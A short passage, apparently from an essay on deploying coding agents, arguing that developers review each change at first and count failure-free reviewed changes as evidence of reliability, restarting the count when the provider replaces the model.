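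For a coding agent, this could mean having a developer review every change at first. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, yet unacceptable when nobody checks its work.

Reviewed work also adds evidence, and it comes from the team's actual tasks. At ten changes a week, an agent would need about 30 weeks without a failure to reach 299 passes. If the provider replaced the model in week 20, the team would have to start counting again.
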